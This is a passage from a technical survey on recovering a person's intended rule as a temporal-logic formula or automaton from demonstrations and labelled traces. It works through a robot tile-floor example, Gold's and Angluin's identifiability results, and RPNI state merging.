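# Recovering a Person's Intention as a Formal Rule: When Demonstrations and Queries Are Enough

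## What it means to recover an intention as a rule

Specification inference means working out a precise rule from the behaviour or answers of a person who follows it. It draws on formal methods (the mathematical description and checking of what systems do), the theory of learning languages from examples, and robotics, where showing a machine a job is often easier than describing it. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) lists two ways to obtain such a rule. A person can state it explicitly, either as a formula or in an easier form that software translates into a formula, or an algorithm can learn it from examples of good behaviour and sometimes also of bad behaviour.

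Learning a rule is appealing because writing one is hard, even for people who know what they want. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a delivery robot whose user wants every pickup followed by a delivery, with no second pickup in between. The user can judge whether a given run was right, but few users could write the matching formula, which puts an "until" inside a "next" inside an "always".

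A small example, adapted from *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017), shows most of the difficulties. A teacher steers a robot over a tiled floor. Blue tiles are water, brown tiles are dryers, yellow tiles are chargers and red tiles are lava. She wants the robot to reach a charger without touching lava. She also wants it never to enter a charger while wet, so after crossing water it must pass over a dryer before it charges. An observer has to work out her intention from the route.

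### Traces, demonstrations and labels

A proposition is a fact that either holds or fails at a given moment. The four propositions here are water, dryer, charger and lava. A trace is a finite sequence of steps, each recording which propositions hold. A robot that crosses plain floor, then water, then a dryer, and then reaches the charger leaves the trace "floor, water, dryer, charger", where "floor" means that none of the four holds. "Wet" is not one of the propositions, so the observer has to infer it from earlier steps. This makes a rule that depends on wetness harder to recover than "never touch lava", which can be checked one tile at a time. The choice of propositions also limits which rules the observer can recover. For example, these traces contain nothing about speed, so the observer can't recover a rule about speed from them.

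A formal rule, or specification, classifies every possible trace as acceptable or unacceptable, so mathematically it is the set of acceptable traces. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) distinguish this set from the formula or diagram that describes it, since many formulas can describe the same set.

A demonstration is a trace that a person produces while attempting the intended task. The attempt can fail, so the trace may not be an acceptable one. In the 2021 version of the tile world, wind pushes the robot one way with probability 1/32 whatever the teacher does. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) opens with a robot that fails to reach the yellow tile, though a viewer can still tell that the goal was to reach it and avoid the red ones. Treating every demonstration as a correct example assumes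 that the teacher always succeeded.

Positive-only data contain only acceptable traces, while labelled data also contain unacceptable ones and mark each trace as one or the other. Suppose the teacher accepts a route that goes from the water to a dryer and then to the charger, and rejects a route straight from the water to the charger. The rule "avoid lava and reach a charger" accepts both routes, so it is inconsistent with her labels. Adding a rule against charging while wet fixes this. Without the rejected route, the data would fit the original rule as well as the extended one. Separate theorems cover whether positive-only data can ever be enough.

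### The rule as a formula and as a machine

Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) is a language for rules of this kind. De Giacomo and Vardi define its semantics in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. It has four main operators besides "and", "or" and "not". A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at the first step.

| Operator | True at a step when | On the trace "floor, water, dryer, charger" |
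|---|---|---|
| always (G) | the condition holds at this step and all later ones | "always not lava" is true at step 1 |
| eventually (F) | the condition holds at this step or a later one | "eventually charger" is true at step 1, because of step 4 |
| next (X) | a following step exists and the condition holds there | "next dryer" is true at step 2; any "next" is false at step 4 |
| until (U) | the second condition holds now or later, and the first holds at every step before that | "not charger until dryer" is true at step 1 |

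The end of the trace causes most of the surprises. "Next" is false at the last step, whatever formula it applies to, so *Time to Reason* (2026) also uses a weak version that is true there. On a finite trace, "always eventually charger" means only that the last step is a charger, and it doesn't require repeated charging.

"Until" has a trap that matters for the teacher's rule. A natural first attempt is "always, if water, then not charger until dryer". This formula rejects a robot that gets wet and then stops for the day, since "until" requires the dryer to turn up. The teacher has no objection to that robot. Her rule needs a second option, that the robot never charges again:

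G( water → ( (¬charger U dryer) ∨ G ¬charger ) )

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues express the same condition with operators that refer to the past: whenever the robot is at a charger and has ever touched water, it has not touched water since its last visit to a dryer.

An automaton (in full, a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA) is a machine with finitely many states that processes a trace one step at a time. The teacher's rule needs three:

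- Dry is the starting state. Water moves the machine to wet, and every other tile leaves it in dry.
- From wet, a dryer moves the machine back to dry and a charger moves it to violated. Other tiles change nothing.
- Violated has no way out.

The machine accepts a trace that ends in dry or wet. The trace "floor, water, dryer, charger" takes it through the states dry, wet, dry and dry, so it accepts. Without the dryer step, it goes through dry, wet and violated, so it rejects. The 2017 paper counts the memory as two bits, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has charged while wet. Two bits allow four combinations, but three states are enough because wetness no longer affects the result after a violation. A robot that never moves also satisfies this automaton. The full task adds two other requirements, avoiding lava and reaching a charger.

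Automata can express more than LTLf can. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example "the trace has an even number of steps", which a two-state automaton can express but no LTLf formula can. A learner that searches only LTLf formulas will never return such a rule, however clearly someone demonstrates it.

A reward machine is an automaton that outputs numerical rewards instead of a final verdict. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having a finite set of states, a function that takes the current state and the propositions true at this step to the next state, and a function that sets the reward. In the paper's example, an office robot moves the machine from its first state to its second by picking up coffee. Delivering the coffee from there gives a reward of 1, and stepping on a decoration at any point ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the office doorway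 gives 1 if the robot has coffee and 0 if it doesn't, so the reward depends on the machine's state as well as the robot's location. *RM-VLM* (2026) uses a close variant and describes the states as external memory. For the tile floor, a reward machine could give 1 for charging in the dry state and 0 for charging in the wet state.

### When data can separate two rules

Identifiability is a property of a rule together with a source of data. Two rules are separable if the source would produce different data depending on which one was true; otherwise, no amount of data from that source can distinguish them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formalizes this for rewards, and the definition carries over to rules. Let f(R) be the data that the source produces when R is true. Then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent for that source exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂),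 and a learner can at best identify the group of equivalent candidates that contains the true one. Because the definition assumes unlimited data, it doesn't specify how many demonstrations a learner needs.

On a floor with no water, the teacher's rule and having no rule about water lead to the same demonstrations. If the observer can instead write any trace and ask the teacher to judge it, the two-step trace "water, charger" distinguishes them. Jha and Rushby (2022), in *Inferring and Conveying Intentionality*, mention a subtler rival, that the robot should wet and dry itself before charging. Every demonstration that goes through water and then a dryer fits both this rival and the teacher's rule. A trace in which a dry robot drives straight to the charger tells them apart, because only the teacher's rule accepts it.

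*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) calls leftover ambiguity harmless for a given use when all the candidates that fit lead to the same outcome in that use. A robot that will only work on the waterless floor can do without the rule about charging while wet, but it needs that rule once somebody moves it to a floor with a puddle.

### Three different things to recover

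Recovering the rule can mean learning one that accepts the same traces as the person's. Roy and Huang define equivalence of formulas this way, and also define a weaker version that compares only the traces that can occur in a given environment. The forward-looking formula, the backward-looking formula and the three-state automaton are equivalent in the stronger sense, since they accept the same traces on tiles of a single colour.

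Recovering an intention can also mean learning a rule that leads to the same behaviour in one setting, which is a weaker result. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) calls two reward machines policy-equivalent when, in a given environment, the best way to act is the same under both at every place and after every history. Machines that give identical rewards on every trace are always policy-equivalent, but policy-equivalent machines can give different rewards. In the paper's block-stacking example, a robot should build configuration a and then b without passing through d. Success gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, while passing through d gives 0.2 once and then nothing. In either case the robot can no longer affect its reward, so its best policy is to move at random, and an observer can't tell the good ending from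 the bad one. With up to four states allowed, the algorithm found more than 1,000 machine structures that fitted the behaviour. With three, it found a machine smaller than the true one that fitted just as well.

The third possible meaning concerns what the person has in mind. Two teachers might accept and reject exactly the same traces on the tile floor, one out of fear of a short circuit and the other to follow the manual. If a waterproof socket were fitted, the first teacher would drop the rule and the second would keep it. The traces cover water, dryer, charger and lava but not the socket, so even a verdict on every possible trace would not distinguish the two intentions. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a related gap in robots that plan from translated instructions. The guarantee of correctness is relative to the translated rule, the way its terms are matched to objects, and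 the modelled actions. Someone still has to check whether the translation expresses the task the user intended.

### Regularities that look like rules

Suppose a long log shows that the robot never entered the charger while wet. The teacher's rule would explain this, but so would other things.

She may have a cost preference. If charging a wet robot takes ten minutes longer, for example, she may visit the dryer whenever the detour is shorter than that. If the dryer were far enough away, she would charge the robot wet and wouldn't regret it. It may also be a habit. She learned the job on a floor where the dryer stood in her way, and she still drives over it whether the robot is wet or dry, though she would happily accept a run that skipped it. Or the surroundings may impose the pattern. If a dryer fills the only doorway to the charger, no robot can arrive wet, so we can't infer her intentions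 from the log. It would be a mistake to infer a rule from any of these logs, and telling a rule from a habit requires separate tests.

Behavior that follows a real rule can also suggest a false one. The simulated agent in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) has to avoid blue cells until it reaches a red one, and each move has a 0.02 probability of taking it in one of the other three directions instead. It therefore keeps its distance from blue cells wherever it can. An observer who ignored these accidental moves might conclude that the cells next to blue ones were forbidden too.

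Some methods, such as *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025), build in part of this distinction by treating the task reward and the logical constraint as separate objects. *ILCL* searches for a constraint under which reward-seeking behaviour resembles the demonstrations. This separation helps with costs only to the extent that the reward already includes them. If the reward omits the ten minutes of slow charging, the learner may well attribute the teacher's detours to a constraint.

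### Why a rule and not a reward

The established alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, recovers a numerical reward that the demonstrator seems to be maximising. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues object first that such rewards usually depend only on the current situation, so they cannot reward a dry charge but not a wet one. One could add the whole history to the description of the situation, but its size would then grow exponentially. The objection holds for rewards without memory but not for reward machines, which keep track of the history and still give numerical rewards.

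Their argument from composition is stronger. When two rules are joined by "and", the combined rule rejects whatever either of them rejects. Adding two rewards doesn't guarantee this, because the outcome depends on their relative scales, so a large enough reward for charging can outweigh the penalty for lava. In their experiment, the robot already had the rule about lava and chargers, and they joined the newly inferred rule about wetness to it. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) relies on the same property at a larger scale. Its robots learn single behaviours from labelled demonstrations, and a temporal formula combines them only at deployment. Training directly on every sequence of K behaviours drawn from M would take at least M^K specifications, which is 10,000 for sequences of four drawn from ten behaviours.

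Rules also suit verification. Given the automaton and a model of the floor, a program can check whether any route leads to the violated state, or plan only routes that avoid it.

The 2017 paper's evidence on transfer is a single gridworld example. With the water and dryers removed, the researchers learned a reward from the demonstrations, and an agent maximising it with a discount factor of 0.69 (which makes later rewards count for less) avoided the lava and recharged. When they removed one charger, the route with the highest discounted reward went through the lava, under the same reward and discount factor. The rule "never lava, eventually charger" needs no adjustment in the changed gridworld. The example shows that learned rewards can fail this way, but not how often they do, and the researchers acknowledge that a different discount factor could have prevented the failure. A wrongly inferred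 rule would also transfer unchanged, so its mistakes would carry over.

A rule can express whether an attempt succeeds, but not how well. "Run as fast as possible", for example, is not a condition that an attempt either meets or fails. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reply that one can often restate such aims as conditions: if every moment on the track carries some chance of losing, a runner who only wants to win will run flat out anyway. This works for races but helps less for a teacher whose robot is wet, nearly out of power and far from any dryer. She may think recharging once while wet is much better than a dead battery, and far better than a route through lava. The full task rejects all three outcomes without ranking them, whereas a reward machine could give each a different number.

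## Deciding whether good examples alone could ever be enough

The teacher on the tile floor rejected one route, from the water straight to the charger, which ruled out the wider rule "avoid lava and reach a charger". Demonstrations never include a rejected route. Whether an observer can identify the intended rule without one depends on the candidate class, the set of rules the observer is willing to consider. For some classes, no number of positive examples is enough.

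E. Mark Gold proved this in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). He was partly interested in how children learn to speak, so he wrote about languages, which he defined as sets of strings. If we replace "string" with "trace", a language is a formal rule, and his results still apply.

### Gold's model of learning

In Gold's model, a teacher picks one rule from a class that the learner knows and presents examples one at a time, forever. In a text, Gold's term for a positive-only presentation, each example is an acceptable trace and every acceptable trace appears at least once. The teacher chooses the order and may repeat traces. The learner guesses a rule after each example. The learner succeeds if, after finitely many guesses, it settles on one correct description and never changes it. It identifies a class in the limit if it succeeds for every rule in the class and every order of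 presentation.

The learner can't tell when it has succeeded. Suppose the class contains all finite sets of traces and the learner always guesses the set it has seen so far. Once every acceptable trace has appeared, the guess is right and stays right, but the learner can't rule out a new trace appearing later. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) point out in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* that it is in general undecidable whether the learner has reached its final guess.

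Any single rule is trivially learnable, because a learner can output that rule whatever the data. Gold's results are therefore about classes of rules, and it makes no sense to ask whether "never charge while wet" is learnable on its own. In cognitive science, some have used Gold's theorem to argue that children must be born with some knowledge of language, although Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about what the theorem shows.

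Gold's model sets no deadline and no limit on computing time. *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021) describes it as a popular formal model of learning until the 1980s, when Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which asks for a nearly right answer, with high probability, from a limited number of examples. Because Gold's learner already has unlimited data and time, adding more of either would not overturn his negative results. A positive result in his model can still be useless in practice, since the learner may need more data or time than is available.

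### One rule too many

Gold proved that no learner can identify, from positive-only data, a class that contains every finite set of traces and at least one infinite set. To see why, suppose the robot circles the floor some number of times before it charges, and only the number of laps matters. The candidate rules are "at most k laps", for every k from 0 upwards, and "any number of laps". This class doesn't contain every finite set of traces, but the proof still applies because it requires only a growing chain of rules and a rule that covers them all.

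Take any learner and let an adversary choose the demonstrations.

1. The adversary shows a run with no laps, again and again. This is a proper text for "at most 0 laps", so a successful learner must guess that rule at some point.
2. As soon as it does, the adversary switches to one-lap runs. If these went on for ever, the whole sequence would be a text for "at most 1 lap", so the learner must come round to that guess.
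3. The adversary then switches to two-lap runs, then to three-lap runs, and so on, each time waiting for the matching guess.

If the learner never makes the matching guess at some stage, it has failed on that stage's bounded rule. If it makes the matching guess at every stage, the adversary eventually shows every possible number of laps, so the complete sequence is a text for "any number of laps". On that text the learner guesses a bounded rule infinitely often, so it never settles on the right rule. The general proof is the same, except that the adversary lists the infinite rule's traces and uses the first one, the first two, the first three and so on as the finite rules.

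The difficulty comes from combining "any number of laps" with bounded rules that have arbitrarily high limits. Without "any number of laps", the learner can guess that the limit is the largest number it has seen, and this works for every bounded rule. The class is also easy to learn if it contains "any number of laps" but no bounded rule above ten. The learner then guesses the largest number seen until an eleven-lap run appears, and "any number" after that.

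Gold's theorem applies to two of the most natural classes of rules, LTLf formulas and automata. An LTLf formula can accept only one trace, by fixing which propositions hold at each step and where the trace ends, and joining such formulas with "or" can describe any finite set of traces. Other LTLf formulas, such as "always not lava", accept infinitely many traces. So for any learner that can return every LTLf formula, there is some teacher whose rule it can't identify from demonstrations alone. The same is true of a learner that can return every automaton.

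### How rejected traces remove the obstacle

In Gold's version of labelled data, which he called an informant, every possible trace eventually appears with its label. The learner can then succeed by listing the candidates in a fixed order and always guessing the first one that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong candidate listed before the true rule disagrees with it about some trace, and seeing that trace rules out the candidate permanently. Only finitely many candidates come before the true rule, so the learner eventually reaches it and keeps guessing it from then on.

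This works for any class whose members a program can list and check against traces, including all LTLf formulas and all automata. According to *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (Horning, 1969), complete labelled data is enough to identify even the context-sensitive languages, but a text, which contains only positive examples, is not enough even for the far smaller class of languages that automata accept.

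Horning also explains why the same method fails on positive-only data, even when the list runs from the simplest candidate to the most complex. "Any number of laps" appears somewhere in the list, so only finitely many of the bounded rules can come before it. If the true rule is a bounded one that comes later, every run the teacher shows also fits "any number of laps", so the learner never moves past it. A single rejected run would eliminate it.

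### The tell-tale condition

Dana Angluin found the dividing line between classes that positive-only data can settle and classes that they can't, in *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages from Positive Data* (1980). Let L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on be the candidate rules, each regarded as a set of traces. A tell-tale for the rule Lⱼ is a finite, non-empty set of traces Tⱼ such that

- Tⱼ ⊆ Lⱼ, and
- for every candidate Lₖ, if Tⱼ ⊆ Lₖ ⊆ Lⱼ, then Lₖ = Lⱼ.

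A tell-tale for a rule is a finite sample of its traces that no strictly narrower candidate accepts in full. For "at most 3 laps", one three-lap run is a tell-tale, since every narrower candidate rejects it. "Any number of laps" has no tell-tale, because if the longest run in a finite sample has m laps, the narrower rule "at most m laps" also accepts the whole sample.

Every rule in an identifiable class must have a tell-tale, a finite sample of traces it accepts that no narrower rule in the class also accepts in full. Lange and colleagues derive this from an earlier result by Lenore and Manuel Blum. If a learner succeeds on a rule, there must be some finite sample of acceptable traces after which no further acceptable trace changes its guess. Otherwise, an adversary could keep the guess changing forever. If a narrower candidate also accepted everything in that sample, a teacher with the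 narrower rule could show the sample and continue with other traces her rule accepts, and the learner would wrongly stay with the wider rule.

Conversely, a procedure that lists the members of each tell-tale is enough, even if it never indicates that a list is complete. The learner guesses the earliest candidate that accepts all the traces seen so far and whose tell-tale members listed so far have all appeared among those traces.

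On the tile floor, adding a ban on charging while wet to "avoid lava and reach a charger" makes the rule strictly narrower. A tell-tale for the wider rule must therefore include a run in which the robot charges while wet. A teacher who doesn't mind wet charging has to demonstrate it at least once, or the observer will have no grounds for preferring the wider rule.

Positive examples never contradict a guess that is too wide, which is a good reason to always guess the narrowest candidate that fits. A learner can always follow this policy when the class is finite. But Lange and Zeugmann found infinite classes that an algorithm can identify only if it sometimes guesses too wide a rule and later withdraws it, even though the data never contradicted it. Such classes are rather artificial; the standard example encodes the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a program ever stops.

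### Classes that positive-only data can settle

Checking for tell-tales one rule at a time is laborious, so simpler conditions that guarantee them are useful. Angluin's best-known condition is finite thickness, which a class has if each trace belongs to only finitely many of its rules. The first demonstration then leaves finitely many candidates, and Angluin proved that this is enough for identification. The lap rules don't have finite thickness, because a one-lap run fits infinitely many of them.

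A more useful example is the class of patterns built from single tiles by putting parts in sequence and repeating parts, such as "floor one or more times, then water, dryer, charger". If every repeated part has to occur at least once, the class has finite thickness, since a four-step trace can't come from a pattern that requires five steps. If repeated parts may also occur zero times, Angluin showed that the class is no longer identifiable once there are two kinds of tile. The problem is the same as with the laps. The patterns that allow at most one block of water tiles followed by dryer tiles, at most two, at most three and so on form a growing chain, and the class also contains the pattern that allows any number of blocks. Knowing that no step is optional can therefore make these patterns learnable from demonstrations alone.

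Knowing how many ways there are to do the task also matters. A class of rules with finite thickness is identifiable, and so is the class of rules of the form "one of up to three of these", or up to any other fixed number. Lange and colleagues give an example where this fails when the number of alternatives is unlimited. The basic class contains a rule that accepts everything and, for each trace, a rule that accepts only that trace. Each trace is accepted by just two of these rules, so the class has finite thickness. But combining the single-trace rules without limit produces every finite set of traces, so Gold's theorem applies again.

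Angluin's reversible languages are identifiable for a different reason. In the simplest case, the learner assumes that if two beginnings can both lead to success with the same ending, then every ending that works after one also works after the other. This assumption lets it generalise broadly from a few traces, but it doesn't hold for the teacher's rule. She accepts "floor, dryer, charger" and "water, dryer, charger", so the learner would treat "floor" and "water" as interchangeable. She also accepts "floor, charger", so the learner would conclude that she accepts "water, charger", which she forbids. Broader versions of the class apply the assumption only when the two beginnings share their last k steps, but this doesn't help because the robot stays wet however many plain tiles it crosses after the water.

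### Why a bound on size is enough

Any finite class is identifiable from a text. With a fixed set of propositions, there are only finitely many LTLf formulas of at most, say, twelve symbols, so Gold's barrier does not apply to them. For each rival that rejects some trace the true rule accepts, we can pick one such trace. These traces form a finite collection, which Angluin called a characteristic set, and any candidate that accepts all of them must accept everything the true rule accepts. Once they have all appeared in the text, the true rule is the narrowest candidate that still fits.

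The argument works only for an observer who prefers narrow rules. An observer who prefers short formulas would return "true", the formula that accepts every trace, after any set of demonstrations. The two preferences can select the same formula when rejected traces rule out the short, permissive ones, but they select different formulas when all the examples are positive.

The observer also has to know the bound in advance. If it considers formulas of every size, its candidates are again all LTLf formulas. It can't start with a small bound and raise it when no formula fits the data, because "true" always fits. If the bound is too small for the teacher's rule, every candidate consistent with a complete text accepts all her traces and some that she forbids, and no demonstration will reveal the mistake. A generous bound avoids this but requires more demonstrations and a harder search.

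### What a text contains and demonstrations don't

All these positive results assume a complete text, in which every acceptable trace eventually appears. No teacher provides one, because people mostly show traces that are convenient for them. For example, a teacher whose rule accepts a run that visits the water and the dryer fifty times before charging will never show that run.

A trace that never appears in a complete text is unacceptable, but one missing from a log of demonstrations may just be inconvenient to produce. An observer that guesses the narrowest rule will therefore mistake a habit of driving over the dryer for a prohibition on skipping it, even with only two candidate rules, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't correct the mistake.

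The observer doesn't need a complete text, though. For a finite class, the demonstrations only have to include a characteristic set, which has at most one trace for each rival. A teacher who knew the candidates could supply this set deliberately. A text also contains no failures. If the wind blows the robot into the lava and the observer counts that run as acceptable, it will permanently discard every candidate that forbids lava.

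A robot that only has to act acceptably may not need to identify the rule. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, under broad conditions, a learner that sees only positive examples can learn to produce new acceptable strings, even when it can't identify the language. The result doesn't help an observer that has to judge other people's runs or check a planned run against the rule.

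### When demonstrations arrive at random

If we know how often each acceptable trace should appear, its absence is evidence. Suppose that under the rule "any number of laps" the teacher tosses a fair coin before each lap to decide whether to stop. One run in sixteen would then have four or more laps. The probability of seeing no such run in a hundred demonstrations is (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0016, so an observer who has seen none has good reason to favour "at most 3 laps". This inference fails in Gold's proof because an adversary chooses the demonstrations and can withhold long runs for an arbitrarily long time.

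Horning turned this idea into a general method. Each of his candidates is a stochastic grammar, that is, a rule together with a probability for every string it accepts, and the examples are independent draws from the true one. The learner chooses the grammar G that maximises

P(G) × P(sample | G),

where P(G) is the probability the learner gave G in advance. A wide rule has to spread its probability over more strings, so it usually gives a lower probability to the sample. In one of his examples, ten strings with 32 symbols in total fit both a grammar that accepts everything and a more selective one that the computer scientist Jerome Feldman had proposed. The grammar that accepts everything takes 15 bits to write down and 64 bits to encode the sample. Feldman's takes 23 bits and about 51. The total is about five bits lower for Feldman's, which makes it roughly 40 times as probable.

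Horning proved that the probability of his procedure guessing anything but the best grammar approaches zero as the sample grows. The best grammar is the one assigned the highest probability in advance, among those that generate the strings with the right frequencies. Unrepresentative samples can still mislead the learner, but they become vanishingly rare. The advance probabilities can be almost arbitrary, as long as none is zero, because a poor choice only delays the result.

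The assumption about sampling is much harder to meet. Horning called independence a strong condition. He thought it almost certainly held for photographs of particle tracks, one of his intended applications, but said it didn't hold at all for some others. The proof still works without independence if the relative frequencies converge to the right values. A person's demonstrations may well not meet this weaker condition either. Someone who has found a good route tends to repeat it, and the observer rarely knows how often that person would have chosen other routes.

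Angluin returned to the question in *Identifying Languages from Stochastic Examples* (1988). She showed that a learner given random examples can identify, with probability one, classes that Gold's theorem excludes, provided the probabilities come from a computable family the learner knows. Without any restriction on the probabilities, the learner can identify only classes that it could also identify from a text.

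The lap rules show why. We start with a teacher who makes either no laps or one, and wait until the learner has almost certainly settled on "at most 1 lap". We then give two-lap runs a probability so small that the learner would almost certainly not have seen one by that point. Once the learner has almost certainly settled on "at most 2 laps", we add three-lap runs with a far smaller probability, and so on. This produces a single fixed distribution over all numbers of laps, and a learner that samples from it will almost surely keep returning to bounded rules forever.

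*Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) falls between these extremes. Its learner needs a way to compute a lower bound on how often a given string occurs in a given language, but not the exact probabilities. In the teacher's case, the bound might be that if she allowed wet charging, she would do it in at least one run in fifty. This is easier to defend than a full distribution, but somebody still has to justify the number. The paper also defines a probabilistic version of the tell-tale, which gives Angluin's 1980 learner as a special case.

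### Watching the work as well as the result

Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, change the data in another way, by letting the learner see some of how the demonstrator works. Their learner has to recover a function, such as the one that maps an arrangement of tiles to the finished job. Gold also showed that no algorithm can identify every computable function from pairs of inputs and outputs, even if every input appears. Working through a list of candidate programs fails because some never finish on some inputs, and the learner can't tell a slow program from one that will run forever.

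A rough idea of how long the demonstrator took is enough to fix this. In a time-bound observation, each example comes with an upper limit on the number of steps, correct up to some unknown constant factor. The learner runs the first few programs on its list for a limited time on every input seen so far and guesses the first one that gives all the right outputs in time. If none does, it tries more programs and allows more time. Papazov and Flammarion prove that this method identifies every function a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute, including functions that are undefined on some inputs. For other kinds of demonstrator, they also assume that a Turing machine can simulate any physical device with a limited slowdown.

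A policy trajectory contains more information because it records what the demonstrator looked at, what it changed and where it moved at each step, though not its internal state. For Turing machines, the problem then reduces to learning a finite-state transducer, an automaton that produces an output at every step. The learner can again go through a list, this time of transducers, and will settle on one that reproduces the behaviour.

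These theorems suit real demonstrations better than Gold's because they allow the inputs to come from a restricted source, so the demonstrator need not face every possible situation. However, they require the learner to be right only on inputs from that source. For example, a learner that has watched the teacher only on dry floors need not know what she does on wet ones.

We also can't compute in advance how much data will be needed. Papazov and Flammarion prove that no algorithm, even with full trajectories, has characteristic sets whose total length stays within a limit computable from the demonstrator's description. Their proof uses pairs of machines that both run another program for as many steps as the input is long. If the program hasn't finished by then, both machines stop and behave identically. If it has, one outputs 1 and the other 0. We could use a computable limit to work out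 how long an input we'd have to try to see whether the two machines ever differ, and that would solve the halting problem.

Going through the list also takes more than exponential time in the size of the machine. The paper offers a faster method that merges the states that look most alike. This method provably fails in some cases, but every function defined on all inputs has at least one machine from whose trajectories the method can learn, using a polynomial number of examples. The way a demonstrator chooses to carry out a task can evidently make the task much easier to learn.

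The main limitation of learning a rule from good examples alone is that they reveal only the teacher's procedure. A deterministic teacher produces one run for each starting situation, but a formal rule must also classify the runs she didn't choose. If she always drives over the dryer, the learner will reproduce the detour exactly and still not know whether she would accept a run without it.

### Choosing a candidate class

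In practice, an observer with only demonstrations can proceed as follows.

1. Write down the propositions, the form the rules may take and any bound on their size, with a reason to think that the person's rule is among them.
2. Check that every candidate has a tell-tale. A growing chain of rules together with a rule that covers them all, as with the laps, is the pattern to look for. If there is one, cap the chain, drop the covering rule or collect some rejected traces.
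3. For each candidate, write down the traces that would rule out its rivals, and ask whether this person would ever produce them.
4. Guess the narrowest candidate that fits. If the trace that separates two candidates is one the person would never show, report both.
5. If the guess relies on how often traces occur, state the assumed frequencies.

Suppose the observer of the tile floor considers only three rules. Rule A requires the robot to avoid lava and reach a charger. Rule B adds that the robot must never charge while wet. Rule C, the odd rival that Jha and Rushby mention, adds to B that the robot must get wet and dry off before it charges. Each rule is narrower than the one before it.

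| True rule | Trace the observer needs to see | Would the teacher show it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | "water, charger" | Perhaps never, if a dryer is always handy |
| B | "floor, charger" | Yes, whenever there is a dry route |
| C | any acceptable run | Yes |

If the log contains a direct run from plain floor to the charger but no wet charging, the observer will settle on B and should state three assumptions: the teacher's rule is one of the three candidate rules, every recorded run was a success, and the teacher would have done wet charging by now if she allowed it. The third assumption is the doubtful one, and the observer wouldn't need it if he could ask her.

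## Fitting the smallest rule to recorded traces

Suppose the teacher can't answer questions yet, but she has marked each of four recorded runs acceptable or unacceptable. A learner that works from a fixed set of traces like this is called a passive learner. It usually looks for the smallest rule that gets every label right. The size of an automaton is its number of states. The size of a formula is its number of distinct subformulas, so "water → next dryer" has size 4, counting "water", "dryer", "next dryer" and the whole formula.

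| Trace | Teacher | water → next dryer | water → eventually dryer |
|---|---|---|---|
| floor, charger | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| water, dryer, charger | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| water, charger | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| water, floor, charger | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| water, floor, dryer, charger | no label yet | rejects | accepts |

Both formulas, each of size 4, fit the four labels, and no smaller formula does. A formula of size 3 or less either mentions only one proposition or joins two with a single operator. One proposition isn't enough, because whichever we choose, some accepted trace and some rejected trace look the same. Joining two with a single operator also fails on these traces. The two formulas are therefore tied, but they disagree about the fifth trace, which the teacher would accept.

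Neither formula is her rule. Both test for water only at the first step, so both accept "floor, water, charger". If she also rejects that trace, putting "always" in front of each formula makes both reject it, but they still classify the fifth trace differently. The formula given earlier for her rule has size 9, and the shorter version G(water → ¬(¬dryer U charger)) has size 8. A learner that tries small formulas first will keep returning shorter substitutes until her labels rule them all out.

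### Merging states

State merging starts with an automaton that accepts only the recorded acceptable traces, then simplifies it. The best-known version is RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), by José Oncina and Pedro García. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes RPNI by colouring states red if they will stay in the final automaton and blue if they are the next candidates for merging. RPNI works as follows on the four labelled traces.

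1. Build a prefix tree, which has one state for each beginning of an accepted trace. Here it has six states, on two branches that leave the starting state. Colour the starting state red and its two successors blue.
2. Try merging the state after "floor" with the start. The automaton now allows any amount of plain floor before the charger. It still rejects both unacceptable traces, so keep the merge.
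3. Try merging the state after "water" with the start. The automaton would now accept "water, charger", which the teacher rejected. Undo the merge and colour this state red.
4. Try merging the state after "floor, charger" with the start. No label conflicts with this, so keep the merge. The start is now an accepting state.
5. Try merging the state after "water, dryer" with the start. The merged state has two different transitions for "charger", which a deterministic automaton can't have, so merge their targets too. The labels still fit, and no blue states remain.

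The resulting automaton has two states, which can be recognised as dry and wet. Water leads from dry to wet, a dryer leads back, and plain floor and chargers leave a dry robot dry. The automaton rejects any trace containing a step for which it has no transition. The algorithm has found the distinction behind the teacher's rule from four labels, although wetness isn't one of the propositions. But the robot never crosses plain floor while wet in an accepted trace, so the automaton has no transition for that step and wrongly rejects "water, floor, dryer, charger". It correctly rejects lava, but only because lava never appeared.

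*An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) describes merging as generalisation, because a merge can add accepted traces but never remove any. Only the rejected traces stop the merging. Without them, all six states would merge into one that accepts any mixture of plain floor, water, dryers and chargers.

RPNI runs in time polynomial in the number of prefixes, but it doesn't always find the smallest automaton, because an early merge can block a better one later. A variant called evidence-driven state merging therefore starts with the merges that the most labels support.

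### Samples that guarantee the right automaton

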